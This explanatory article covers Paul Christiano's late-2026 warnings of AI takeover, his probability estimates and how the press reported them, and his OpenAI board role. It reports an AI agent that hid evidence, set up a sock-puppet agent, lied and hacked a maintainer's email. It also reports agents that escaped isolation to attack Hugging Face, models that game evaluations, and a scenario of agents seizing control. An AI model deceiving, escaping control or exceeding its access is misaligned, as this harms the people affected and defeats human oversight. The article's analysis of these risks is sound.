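# Responses to Paul Christiano's November 2026 warnings of an AI takeover

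## What did Christiano say in November 2026?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. In three public lectures and a podcast interview in November 2026, he warned that AI systems might take power from humans within a few years, and possibly within one year. He also called on the leading AI companies to stop part of their research until they could protect it from theft.

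Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he still heads, and served as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026). He saw a meaningful risk that fast progress in AI would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and he thought the industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could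 reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Two months later, Christiano lectured in Toronto on three consecutive nights. He was the speaker for the second year of an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI. In *Driverless*, the journalist Paul Wells (2026) dates the first lecture to Monday 9 November, but Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, dates it to the Tuesday. On 16 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview of about an hour and forty minutes, in which Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not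 for OpenAI's board.

Christiano gave the core of his argument in the September statement, which is a few hundred words long. In the lectures and the podcast, he added an account of how a takeover might happen, a long passage on theft, and the call for a pause.

### What he means by a takeover

Christiano began the first lecture with his conclusion that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Humans could not take back control, and anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military.

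In September, Christiano had written about loss of control, the point at which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they have built. The November statement is about irreversible loss of control.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. He believes that even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination. In the same lecture, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, the remark that the press quoted most widely.

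### AI that does AI research

Christiano says the near-term danger starts inside the AI companies, where AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him calling this automation his main worry for the very short term, because it rapidly raises both the quality and the quantity of AI research labour.

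Christiano uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. When a company's human researchers find a better way to train AI, the company gets a better model, but roughly the same people look for the next improvement. Once AI systems do all of the research, a better training method also produces better researchers, and more of them, since the company can run many copies. They find the next improvement sooner, which improves the researchers again.

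Such a loop could still stall. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, and even a vast number of automated researchers would need chips to run their experiments. Christiano wrote in September that the existing evidence is very uncertain but suggests the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, methods of training AI could improve more in the six months after full automation than in the whole period since the Transformer, the nearly decade-old network design that today's language models use. He believes progress on this scale would produce superintelligence, which is AI much better than humans at almost everything.

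Christiano claims little precision about how soon full automation might come. In the September statement, he noted that OpenAI had predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

By November he was focusing on the near end of that range. He told Patel that it was an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away. He told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely, and that what they had seen was roughly what one would expect shortly before something very bad. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on the podcast Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and its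 main rival, Anthropic, had produced in about a month. He also cited a finding by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, including how far they speed up AI research. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Nichols (2026) took the same message from the lectures, that AI itself will accelerate progress.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano argued that even a system trained only in a data centre, on code and mathematics, could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Part of his reasoning was that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience once it had some.

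### Why such a system might seek power

Christiano thinks the reason an AI system might act against people comes from how companies train AI agents, since great ability alone would not give it one. Companies train these agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score. Christiano wrote in September that companies use this method to train agents to get as much reward as the agents can.

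The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and the two can differ. An agent may come to pursue an unintended goal that went along with high scores in training. Many such goals are easier to achieve with more resources, without interruption and when humans can't see what is going on. So training on reward could, in Christiano's words, lead agents to "undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover up their tracks". Researchers had long regarded this as possible in theory, but he wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggested it was more than a theoretical possibility.

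In Toronto he described one of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had set a challenge for an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In Field's (2026) account, *'Sock puppets'*, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to meet the challenge. A human maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano paraphrased the agent as asking itself whether it could lie to the human and invent supporters to put social pressure on the maintainers.

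Christiano said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), his best-known invention, does not solve the problem. According to Field, Christiano and Hinton presented it as a temporary patch because it rewards a system for getting high ratings and does not teach it to actually help people. Hinton added that getting a system to give answers people like is different from making sure it has the goals its makers intended.

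Christiano argues that an intelligence explosion would make all of this worse, because alignment would become technically harder while the consequences of failure quickly grew more severe. He expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment than they have now, and he writes that most people could then die.

### Why the companies might not notice in time

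Christiano used part of the third lecture to describe a weakness in one safeguard, testing each new AI system and holding back any that behaves badly. He said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Gibbs (2026) notes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that good conduct during an evaluation may therefore not fully show how a system will behave once people are using it.

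Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in just a few months. People would have only those months to see that something was wrong, agree on what it meant and act. He told Patel that the companies probably don't have mature enough risk assessment and governance either to notice when things start to go wrong or to respond properly.

Christiano also does not think anyone has a method that would make noticing unnecessary. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks developers can fix reward hacks, the tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and can build better graders. He expects both to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

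The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out the answer themselves during the intelligence explosion. In his heading for that part of the conversation, Patel compared this to building the plane while flying it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes this hope as the closest thing to a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have. He reports Christiano as saying that things will probably end badly unless the AI systems come up with something clever that humans have not yet thought of.

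### How a takeover could unfold

On the podcast, Christiano described a concrete scenario. In Häggström's retelling, it begins with a large group of AI agents that an AI company uses for its own work. They slip out of control and gain effective command of the company. They then copy themselves to computers elsewhere, until billions of copies of AI systems more capable than humans control the infrastructure that runs on the internet. Finally, the AIs overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the opening to a much larger version of an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano had discussed the same incident in his first lecture.

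The second lecture was about how an AI system working against a company or a government could use people as well as machines. It could recruit people to its cause and set groups with conflicting aims against each other. Governments, technology companies and the public already disagree about AI, and a capable system could use those disagreements.

It could also make it hard for anyone to tell what was going on. Christiano asked his audience to picture a government taking drastic steps to shut AI systems down or reassert control over them. An ordinary person could not easily tell whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI for its own ends. While people argued over that, the authorities would find it harder to intervene.

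### Why weak security makes slowing down costly

If a company saw the danger in time, the natural response would be to slow down. Much of what Christiano said in November concerns why slowing down might have serious drawbacks, and his main reason is theft.

Someone who stole the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would have the model itself. Thieves could also take the companies' research secrets, above all their training methods, which would let a rival with enough computing power build a similar model. Christiano told Patel that if a company produced very powerful AI and then delayed its use for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the systems or the techniques behind them would leak or be stolen.

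The company would then have given up its lead without making anyone safer, since whoever held the stolen copy could carry on. Patel's summary names China as the likely thief and puts the theft in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when it would do the most harm. After that, the American companies could not risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models getting out of control.

In Toronto, Christiano described the same scenario from the government's point of view. In this scenario, the United States concludes that further development is unsafe, but important AI technology has already reached an adversary. Policymakers must choose between continuing work they believe is dangerous and stopping while another country continues. Gibbs reports that Christiano ranked this among the most likely routes to a very bad outcome.

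Rivalry between companies has a similar effect even without theft. Each developer can tell itself that if it holds back, someone else will go ahead, and Christiano warned that this reasoning could start a race to the bottom.

Christiano does not think it would take a skilled spy service to get into AI companies' systems. He said on the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's report, these intruders reached Slack, the workplace chat service, or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to steal most of the algorithmic work. Patel mentioned another case, in which researchers had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code.

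### What he wants to pause, and for how long

Because of the risk of theft, he wants the companies to stop making algorithmic progress while their security is as weak as it is now. He said of this work, "I think they should stop that right now". On the podcast he named both main stages of training, pre-training (in which a model learns from a very large body of data) and the reinforcement learning that comes after it. He said that better methods spread between organisations even in normal times, and that an intruder could take them quickly.

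He also presented the proposal as a matter of US national security, arguing that an adversary may soon have any improvement a company makes under present conditions, and could use it to race ahead if the company later slowed down for safety.

The pause would last until the companies could secure their weights and research secrets. He thought this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

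In the lectures he had made a broader case that relied less on theft. He saw a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it down, and he doubted that they had the means to do so. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said. He therefore favoured slowing immediately, to gain time to build the infrastructure for slowing later. He described this as not training GPT-7, or any bigger and smarter model, while better safeguards were under development, rather than as giving up AI.

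In September he had described roles for both companies and governments. He believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, but that the leading developers could do a lot on their own first. They could strengthen their safety measures, slow down where necessary, share evidence about the risks and how well their precautions work, and move towards common standards.

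Christiano admitted on the podcast that few people share his view on a pause. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not say what anyone at either company thought of the idea.

### His estimates

Between September and November, Christiano gave numerical estimates for several outcomes. Some are conditional probabilities, which apply only if a stated condition is met.

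| Occasion | Outcome | Within | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% | None; all things considered |
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% | None; all things considered |
| First Hinton Lecture | AI takeover | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" | AI development continues as fast as possible |
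| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| Podcast, 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Development stays on its current course and does not slow |

He told the Toronto audience he hoped the true three-year risk was below 50%, because he hoped governments would sharply slow AI development. Even then, he said, it would be exceptionally high. He thought much of the risk lay more than a year away but a meaningful part fell in the next six to twelve months, and he wanted people to react immediately instead of treating the question as abstract.

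When Christiano published the September figures, he cautioned that they reflect his subjective beliefs and give a rough idea of how big he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model that yields precise or stable estimates.

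## What do his probabilities mean, and were they reported correctly?

Christiano's estimates range from 4% to about 50%, but they mostly concern different questions, so a difference between two of them doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind or that a reporter got a number wrong. Two estimates are directly comparable only if they concern the same event, cover the same length of time and are based on the same assumption about how AI companies will behave. The table below lists the estimates by date and converts each takeover or loss-of-control estimate to a yearly risk, assuming the risk is the same every year.

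| Date (2026) | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% | None; all things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% | None; all things considered | About 5% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | "Coin flip" | Developers build as fast as they can | About 21% |
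| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | None stated | About 10% |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Nobody slows down | Does not apply |

Journalists disagree about when the lectures began, so the date of the coin flip needed checking. The AI Safety Foundation, which organised the lectures, gives their dates as 9 to 11 November in its programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). Its page for the first night, *Watch live* (2026), lists the recording under Monday 9 November. So Wells had the right day in his text and Gibbs did not.

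### Converting three years into one

If the risk of a takeover is r each year, the chance of getting through three years without one is (1 − r)³. A 50% risk over three years therefore works out to about 21% a year, and a 15% risk to about 5%. Dividing 50% by three gives 17%, which is too low because the second year's risk applies only if there was no takeover in the first.

Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the calculation, but Christiano's own numbers don't quite fit that assumption. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three, it must be about 6% in each of the second and third years. In Toronto, he also placed much of the risk more than a year away. So for the coin flip, roughly 15% in the first year and 23% in each of the next two would fit his description better than a flat 21%.

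### Why the coin flip does not replace the 15%

Christiano's estimates of 15% in September and 50% in November rest on different assumptions, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean he came to think a takeover was more likely. He called the September figure "all-things-considered", meaning that it accounts for everything he thought might happen, including companies or governments slowing development down. The November figure assumes that developers build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way they can. Christiano does not expect companies like OpenAI to do that, according to Dellinger's (2026) account of the lecture for the technology site Gizmodo, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*.

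One person can hold both numbers on the same day. Call the chance that developers go flat out q, and the three-year risk if they don't s. Then:

15% = q × 50% + (1 − q) × s

If q is 20%, the flat-out case contributes 10 of the 15 percentage points, and s must be a little over 6%. If q is 10%, s is about 11%. These values of q are invented, but they show that someone who expects developers to hold back somewhat can accept coin-flip odds for the flat-out case and still put the overall risk at 15%.

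To judge fairly whether Christiano changed his mind, we would need his all-things-considered estimate of the risk over the three years from November. In the lecture he said only that he hoped it was below 50% and that it "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. Both 15% and 35% are consistent with those remarks.

### Did his one-year estimate go up?

The most comparable figures in the table are the two one-year estimates with no stated condition, 4% in September and about 10% in November. On the podcast, Christiano immediately followed the 10% with a higher figure if developers go full speed ahead, so the 10% presumably already allows for some chance that they take precautions, as the September estimate does.

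The slight difference between the events can't explain the increase. An AI takeover is one way of losing control catastrophically and permanently, so at any given time his estimate for a takeover should be no higher than his estimate for loss of control. The start of the one-year period also moved by about ten weeks, which adds less than half a percentage point on the September figures.

The real difficulty is his wording. When Patel asked where he would place the risk, Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is an answer to the nearest factor of ten. In ratios, a natural way to compare small probabilities, 4% is also nearer to 10% than to 1%, because 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. He could therefore have given Patel the same answer in September without contradicting his own statement.

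There is still good reason to think he had become more worried. He began the interview with what had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and he described a shift from a hypothetical risk to a severe one within six to twelve months. If he meant 10% literally, he can hardly have still held his earlier three-year estimate of 15% either. With 10% in the first year, that total leaves less than 6% for the following two years together, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that much of the risk lay more than a year away. A risk of 10% in each of three years comes to 27%. His overall estimate therefore probably rose between September and mid-November, though it is unclear from his words by how much.

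### What the 10% and the one in three imply together

The one-in-three figure is about what AI will be able to do. The same goes for the headline Patel gave the interview, about AIs that "can overthrow the government": it concerns an ability, and AI systems with that ability might not use it. It is tempting to combine the figure with the 10% to find out how dangerous Christiano thinks a superintelligence would be. If a takeover within the year can happen only when superintelligence arrives within the year, then:

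chance of takeover = chance of superintelligence × chance of takeover given superintelligence

Dividing 10% by one third gives 30%.

However, that calculation combines a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, which assumes that development does not slow, with a 10% chance of takeover, which seems to allow for slowing. The chance of superintelligence would be lower if it also allowed for slowing. If it were one in five, the 10% would imply a 50% risk of takeover given superintelligence. Alternatively, one could keep the one in three and use his estimate of the takeover risk if developers go at full speed. He said only that this was significantly more than 10%. If he meant 15%, the risk given superintelligence would be 45%, and if he meant 20%, it would be 60%.

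Cause and timing also complicate the division. Some of the takeover risk may come from AI that falls short of superintelligence, in which case the risk from superintelligence itself is lower than the division suggests. But a superintelligence that a company finished in the eleventh month might not take over until the fourteenth. Its creation would count towards the one in three, but the takeover wouldn't count towards the 10%, so the eventual risk would be higher than the division suggests.

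In his September statement, Christiano also said he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without more robust alignment, which suggests a probability well above 30%. The 30% is closer to the chance of a takeover within twelve months, with some allowance for people slowing down, than to the chance that a superintelligence built with today's methods would eventually take over.

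### The 20% that came from someone else

The most serious error in the press coverage involves a figure that is not in the table. On 16 November the website Futurism published *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026). In the article, Christiano tells the Toronto audience that there is a very real possibility, "maybe 20 percent", that within a year misaligned AI will stop people going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage.

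Wilkins cites Gizmodo for the lecture. But in the Gizmodo article, published four days earlier, Dellinger attributes that sentence to Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The sentence appears a few paragraphs after the coin flip, in a passage on other researchers who share Christiano's alarm, and Dellinger links it to a post on Shlegeris's X account.

The details favour Dellinger's attribution. The Gizmodo version puts the 20% in brackets and gives examples in a second bracket beginning with "e.g.", which looks like something a person typed. Wilkins has the same words, but with dashes in place of the first brackets and without the examples. He probably had a source for the lecture besides Gizmodo, because he links to the recording and prints a longer version of the coin-flip remark than Dellinger does. But his version of the 20% sentence contains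 nothing that Gizmodo had not already published. Most likely he or an editor took the quotation from further down Dellinger's page and assumed that Christiano was still speaking.

The mistake also changed the meaning of something Christiano did say. In Dellinger's article, the remark about realistic policy responses follows the coin flip. Wilkins put the 20% between the two, so Christiano appears to be saying that a one-year risk of death or enslavement would remain exceptionally high whatever governments did.

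Shlegeris's figure is not comparable to Christiano's takeover estimates in any case, because it covers more outcomes. Wilkins left out the examples of bioweapons being released and major wars starting. Either could wreck ordinary life within a year without any AI system ending up in charge, so a 20% chance of Shlegeris's event and a 10% chance of a takeover need not conflict.

A day later, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал repeated the error in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026) ("OpenAI board member estimates the risk of people dying because of AI within a year"). Citing Futurism, it presented the 20% as Christiano's more specific estimate of the risk, and it also ran the story in Russian. Both outlets criticised Christiano for sitting on OpenAI's board while holding such views, so part of their criticism relied on a statement that another man had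 made.

Futurism had not corrected the article by 17 November, and 24 Канал's version has no correction either. Wilkins links to the same recording that is on the AI Safety Foundation's page for the first night, so readers can check the reporting against it.

### Where the period or the condition went missing

Apart from the 20%, the journalists mostly copied the numbers correctly but left out information needed to interpret them. This affected the coin-flip estimate most, because it means little without both its three-year period and its condition. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), the latest of the news reports compared here, was one of the more careful about keeping the periods separate.

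| Report | Date (November) | Figures | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, Newsweek | 11 | None | Three years | Does not apply |
| Dellinger, Gizmodo | 12 | Coin flip, 4%, 15% | Kept | Kept |
| Wilkins, Futurism | 16 | Coin flip, Shlegeris's 20% | Three years became "the next year or so" | In the quotation, but not in the opening line |
| Constantin, The Next Web | 17 | 10%, more than 10%, one in three | Kept | Kept |
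| 24 Канал | 17 | Coin flip, Shlegeris's 20% | Dropped from the coin flip | Kept |
| EconoTimes | 18 | 10%, near 50% | Kept | Reworded |

Wilkins changed Christiano's coin-flip estimate more than anyone else. He opened by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover over the next year or so. Christiano gave those odds for the most reckless course, so on his account they are close to the worst. Wilkins also shortened the period from three years to about one, which makes the risk higher still. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year, while 50% a year would come to 87.5% over three years.

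EconoTimes made clear that the 10% and the 50% cover different periods and that the 50% is conditional. But it gave the condition as AI labs failing "to take proactive steps". Christiano's condition was that developers race, building as fast and as easily as they can. A company could take no special steps and still move more slowly than that, for example because its ordinary testing takes time. The rewording makes a scenario he did not expect sound like the default. EconoTimes also said the lectures ran until 13 November, but they ended two days earlier.

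Specialists also left out details. In the opening summary of his commentary, Mowshowitz reports Christiano's estimate as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He keeps the condition but omits the three-year time frame, so the figure reads like the chance of disaster at any time. He quotes the podcast estimates in full later in the commentary.

Constantin reported the podcast figures most exactly. She rounds Christiano's answer to "about 10%" in her headline, but then quotes his comparison with 1%, gives his higher figure for developers who race, and says that the one in three applies to superintelligence if the industry does not slow down. Dellinger was similarly exact about the lecture, and added that Christiano regards the September figures as subjective judgments. Dellinger then joked that restraint by the companies would bring the risk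 of "total annihilation" nearer to a dice roll than a coin flip. A dice roll's one in six is close to the September 15%, but that estimate was for loss of control, and Christiano does not assume that a takeover would kill everyone.

Gibbs avoided these problems by giving no probabilities. She wrote that AI "may try to take over" in the next three years, which is weaker than what Christiano said. He described a high risk that AI systems would succeed, which does not include attempts that people stopped.

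Christiano's widely quoted remark about dying in an AI accident gives no probability or date. He called such an accident the most likely cause of death, but the most likely cause need not be a likely one. Heart disease kills more Americans than anything else, yet most Americans die of something else. Wilkins turned the remark into a prediction that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", and 24 Канал repeated it. Wells, who quotes the lectures at length and accurately, ran his article under the line that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said only that the risk of a takeover was high, and that if one happened, it was reasonably likely that many people would die.

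Few reporters mentioned how little precision Christiano claims for his probabilities. *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, was an exception. It gave no percentages and reported that he has no model that could reliably assign a probability to a takeover.

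## Does his seat on OpenAI's board undermine the warning?

Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board is a poor reason to doubt his estimates, since the chance of a takeover does not depend on his position. But the seat does raise a fair question about his conduct, because OpenAI is one of the companies building the technology he fears. Two journalists who covered the Toronto lectures, AJ Dellinger and Joe Wilkins, thought someone with his beliefs should be doing more about the risk.

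### The charge

Dellinger wrote in Gizmodo that when someone says AI will probably kill you, you want to ask why they are "continuing to build the death machine". He acknowledged that Christiano had joined the board to help oversee safety. But he argued that if Christiano believes OpenAI is creating something that could destroy humanity, it is probably fair to expect more than warnings and promises of better oversight. He compared the situation to the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, and asked at what point Christiano would pull it.

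Wilkins was harsher. He thought the warning made little sense from a man with decision-making power at a leading AI company, and wrote that Christiano's actions undermine his position. He asked readers to imagine Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, going back to the office after learning that his work would lead to the destruction of humanity. He also asked why researchers like Christiano, if they meant what they said, weren't spending every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. His article mistakenly attributed another researcher's 20% estimate to Christiano, but his criticism doesn't depend on that figure, since a 15% risk of permanently losing control would be reason enough to act.

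Neither journalist sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. Christiano believes that OpenAI's work could kill most people.
2. He holds a position at OpenAI.
3. Someone who believes that about an organisation should leave it or obstruct its work.

If all three are true, Christiano is not doing what his beliefs require. Readers can then conclude that he is behaving badly or that he doesn't believe what he says.

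One could make the charge stronger than the journalists did. Christiano already knew the risk when he accepted the seat, and he published his 15% estimate the same day, unlike an employee who gradually becomes worried and finds it hard to leave. OpenAI also benefits from having him, because a company under scrutiny for its safety record can point to such a director whether or not it takes his advice. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger.

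### Does he believe OpenAI's work could kill most people?

He does, more or less. In September Christiano included OpenAI in his warning that most people could die.

But the warning was about the whole industry, which affects what he ought to do. In *Terminator 2*, Dyson's company has the only copy of the crucial technology, so the heroes can destroy it and believe they have prevented the war. OpenAI has several competitors, and if it closed tomorrow, Christiano would still think the others were on an unsafe course.

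### What is his position, and what can he do with it?

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and his present role is oversight. He does not build the company's models, so Dellinger's phrase about continuing to build the machine is wrong about him. Wilkins's "decision-making power" is closer but needs some explaining.

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) According to the announcement, Christiano is a full member of the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

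The nonprofit's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main commitments. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

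The committee has used at least some of this power. OpenAI had already given it authority to delay releases in 2024, when it became an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter declined in late 2025 to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and he reported no pushback.

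That testimony appears in a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The group wrote it before Christiano's appointment and has no quarrel with him. The update is still the most useful document for judging his choice, because most of it covers what the committee can't do or may not be able to do.

### Where the committee's power runs out

The committee's best-documented power is to halt releases, which may be too late to prevent the takeover Christiano describes. His scenario begins inside a company, with agents that the company uses for its own research, and could start before any customer has used them. The Delaware commitments let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, but the strongest measure listed in them is halting a release. Perhaps the committee could also stop a training run. OpenAI has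 not published its definition of "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders don't know how far the committee's right of approval extends. Christiano's own proposal for a pause is about research methods, and it isn't clear that his committee could order one even if every member agreed with him.

The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 shows the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised against stopping it as unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

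The committee had no release to block during those weeks. When the group wrote, OpenAI had not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It had said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

The committee is badly placed to find things out for itself. Its members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members presumably rely on what managers tell them and on employees who raise concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, told the committee and two other oversight bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter gives one side of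 a dispute, but if they are right, Christiano will hear less than he would have before.

The nonprofit's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, which in principle lets it change almost anything. In practice, nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, so they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Kolter was the only exception until Christiano joined. A dismissal might also be reversed, as in November 2023, when an earlier board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

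| Action | Can the nonprofit or its committee do it? |
|---|---|
| Delay or halt the release of a model | Yes, and the committee has formally requested two delays |
| Require other safety measures | Yes, but OpenAI has not published the scope |
| Stop a training run or a line of research | Unclear |
| Replace the company's directors | Yes, though most members sit on both boards |
| Slow down other AI companies | No |

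Christiano has one vote on these bodies and joined only in September, so he has more power than an outside critic but much less than Wilkins implies.

### Should someone who believes this leave?

The third premise is the weakest, because whether someone should leave a dangerous organisation depends on what they do there. Suppose an engineer thinks the chemical plant where she works may explode. If she runs the production line, her leaving slows production a little, but if she is a safety inspector, the plant keeps running at the same speed with one fewer inspector.

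Christiano's stated reasons for joining OpenAI's board are those of someone who wants to oversee the company, and he did not mean them as an endorsement of it. He wrote that the committee has "an important and challenging role" and that he hoped to provide expertise at a critical moment. He was encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board, and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks seriously.

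OpenAI would probably have filled the seat without him. The Delaware commitments required that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. That deadline fell in late October 2026, seven weeks after Christiano's appointment. OpenAI could have met it by appointing someone much less worried about losing control of AI.

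None of this shows that he was right to accept the seat. An inspector can do more harm than good if his presence reassures people and nobody acts on his reports. Christiano gave things up to join the board, and joining makes sense if he reduces the risk enough from inside to outweigh them.

The least noticed of these is his government work. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. A note at the end of the Foundation's announcement says he will recuse himself at the Center from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. In effect, the US government lost an experienced evaluator of every company's models when OpenAI's committee gained a part-time member. A TechCrunch report, which Ammon News republished as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer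 to its board of directors* (2026), said the recusal would hardly quell concern about the industry's influence on policymakers. The loss to the government's testing seems to me at least as serious a problem, and the journalists' criticism would be stronger if they mentioned it.

He may also have given up some freedom to speak. A director has reasons to choose his words carefully, and some AI safety researchers who share his fears objected to the appointment on those grounds. His ties to OpenAI had restricted what he could say before. After joining the board, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which restricted criticism of OpenAI, and that he had not previously discussed it publicly. Still, the seat has not kept him quiet. Two months into the job, he said on a popular podcast that OpenAI should stop part of its research immediately.

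Wilkins's version of obstruction would achieve little. A director who tore out the wires would lose his seat the same day, and OpenAI would replace them. If Christiano is right that agreement inside OpenAI and Anthropic would make a pause reasonably likely, persuading the people there would do far more than sabotage, which would turn most of them against him.

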